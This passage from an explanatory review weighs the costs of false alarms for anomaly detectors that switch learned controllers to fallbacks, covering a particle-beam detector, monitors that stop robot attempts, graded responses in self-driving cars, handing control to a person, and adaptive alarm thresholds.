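The detector uses the shape of the beam instead of the controller's activations. Saxena and Scheinker generated 700,000 normal beam profiles and used 680,000 of them to train a network that compresses each profile from 16,000 numbers to three. The detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of those three numbers from the centre of normal operation. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the fallback takes over for that step.

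False alarms do fairly little harm under this arrangement. The fallback starts from the magnet settings that the learned controller recommends rather than from an arbitrary point. The system can also switch back at the next step, because the detector keeps monitoring the beam whichever controller is active.

To test the detector, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre, a change that was not included in training for either the controller or the detector. Distances were mostly about 2 to 4 for normal profiles and rose to about 5 to 6 when the magnet had moved furthest. The paper does not make clear whether these plotted values are squared. If normal profiles follow the three-dimensional Gaussian that the detector assumes, a threshold of 5 on the squared distance would flag about 17% of them, while a threshold of 5 on the distance itself would flag only about 1 in 65,000. Saxena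 and Scheinker do not report a chosen threshold or a false-alarm rate, and they do not show that switching improves control. They leave tests of the complete system under a wider range of faults to future work.

### Stopping a machine or calling a person

When the fallback is to stop, a false alarm can be much worse than a needless mask. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the cost for their simulated robots. After an alarm, the robot abandons its attempt, someone resets the scene, and the robot tries again. The researchers assumed that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt.

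A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only time. When the lack-of-progress monitor caught a failure, it saved an average of 87 timesteps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A needless stop lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets because it ended an attempt that would have succeeded. By the rule $C/(C+G)$, 93% of alarms must be correct to justify stopping, compared with 27% for masking. Only about two thirds of this monitor's alarms were correct, far too few to justify stopping.

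This monitor would have broken even with false alarms in 1.0% of successful episodes. Its threshold was meant to give a rate of 5%, and the actual rate on new episodes was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first timestep would have broken even at a rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the robot controller and the timing of false alarms. These results depend on how often robots fail. In the main tests, about 11% to 14% of attempts failed and no monitor saved money. One monitor did save money when used with a deliberately weakened controller that failed 34% of the time.

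Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery reduced the monitors' net harm by a factor of 3 to 13, but in the main tests still no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

A self-driving car needs graded responses to an alarm, with stronger evidence required for more disruptive ones. Slowing down slightly for a strangely behaving pedestrian delays the car by a few seconds, while a collision may kill someone. If a collision that slowing down would have prevented is a thousand times as bad as a needless slowdown, the car should slow down whenever the chance of such a collision is above about 0.1%. A full stop on a motorway requires stronger evidence because it can cause a crash. Someone who learns what triggers the detector could also stop the car at will, so a detector can create a new way to attack the car even if it never misses a real danger.

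False alarms also add up over a journey. Suppose a car passes 200 people and vehicles an hour and wrongly flags 1% of them, which is two false alarms an hour. Passengers might not notice if the car slowed slightly each time, but they would not tolerate an emergency stop each time.

Handing control to a person avoids switching the machine to a poor fallback, but it takes time and the person's attention. A driver who has not been watching the road may need several seconds to understand what is happening, which makes a late alarm even less useful. If only 3% of alarms are true, as in the example with 0.1% adversaries, the person will deal with about 32 false alarms for every true one and may stop taking alarms seriously.

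Calling a person can at least help prevent later calls. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent asks a mentor what to do if the mentor has not already approved its intended action in a similar enough situation. It follows the mentor's choice and remembers it, so it can take the same action in similar situations without asking again. A defender could similarly add matches against harmless newcomers to the recordings of ordinary play.

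Adjusting an alarm threshold during use works only if the defender knows which cases were harmless. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the activations of a robot's controller and adjusts its threshold this way. In one set of tests, it flagged 94% of failing episodes and wrongly flagged 8% of successful ones when it adjusted the threshold only after successful episodes. When it also adjusted the threshold after failed episodes, the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failing episodes.

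Even with the better rule, the monitor wrongly flagged 19% to 37% of successful episodes under what the paper calls compound drift, when failures also became common. At the 37% rate, it would call a supervisor to more than one in three successful episodes.
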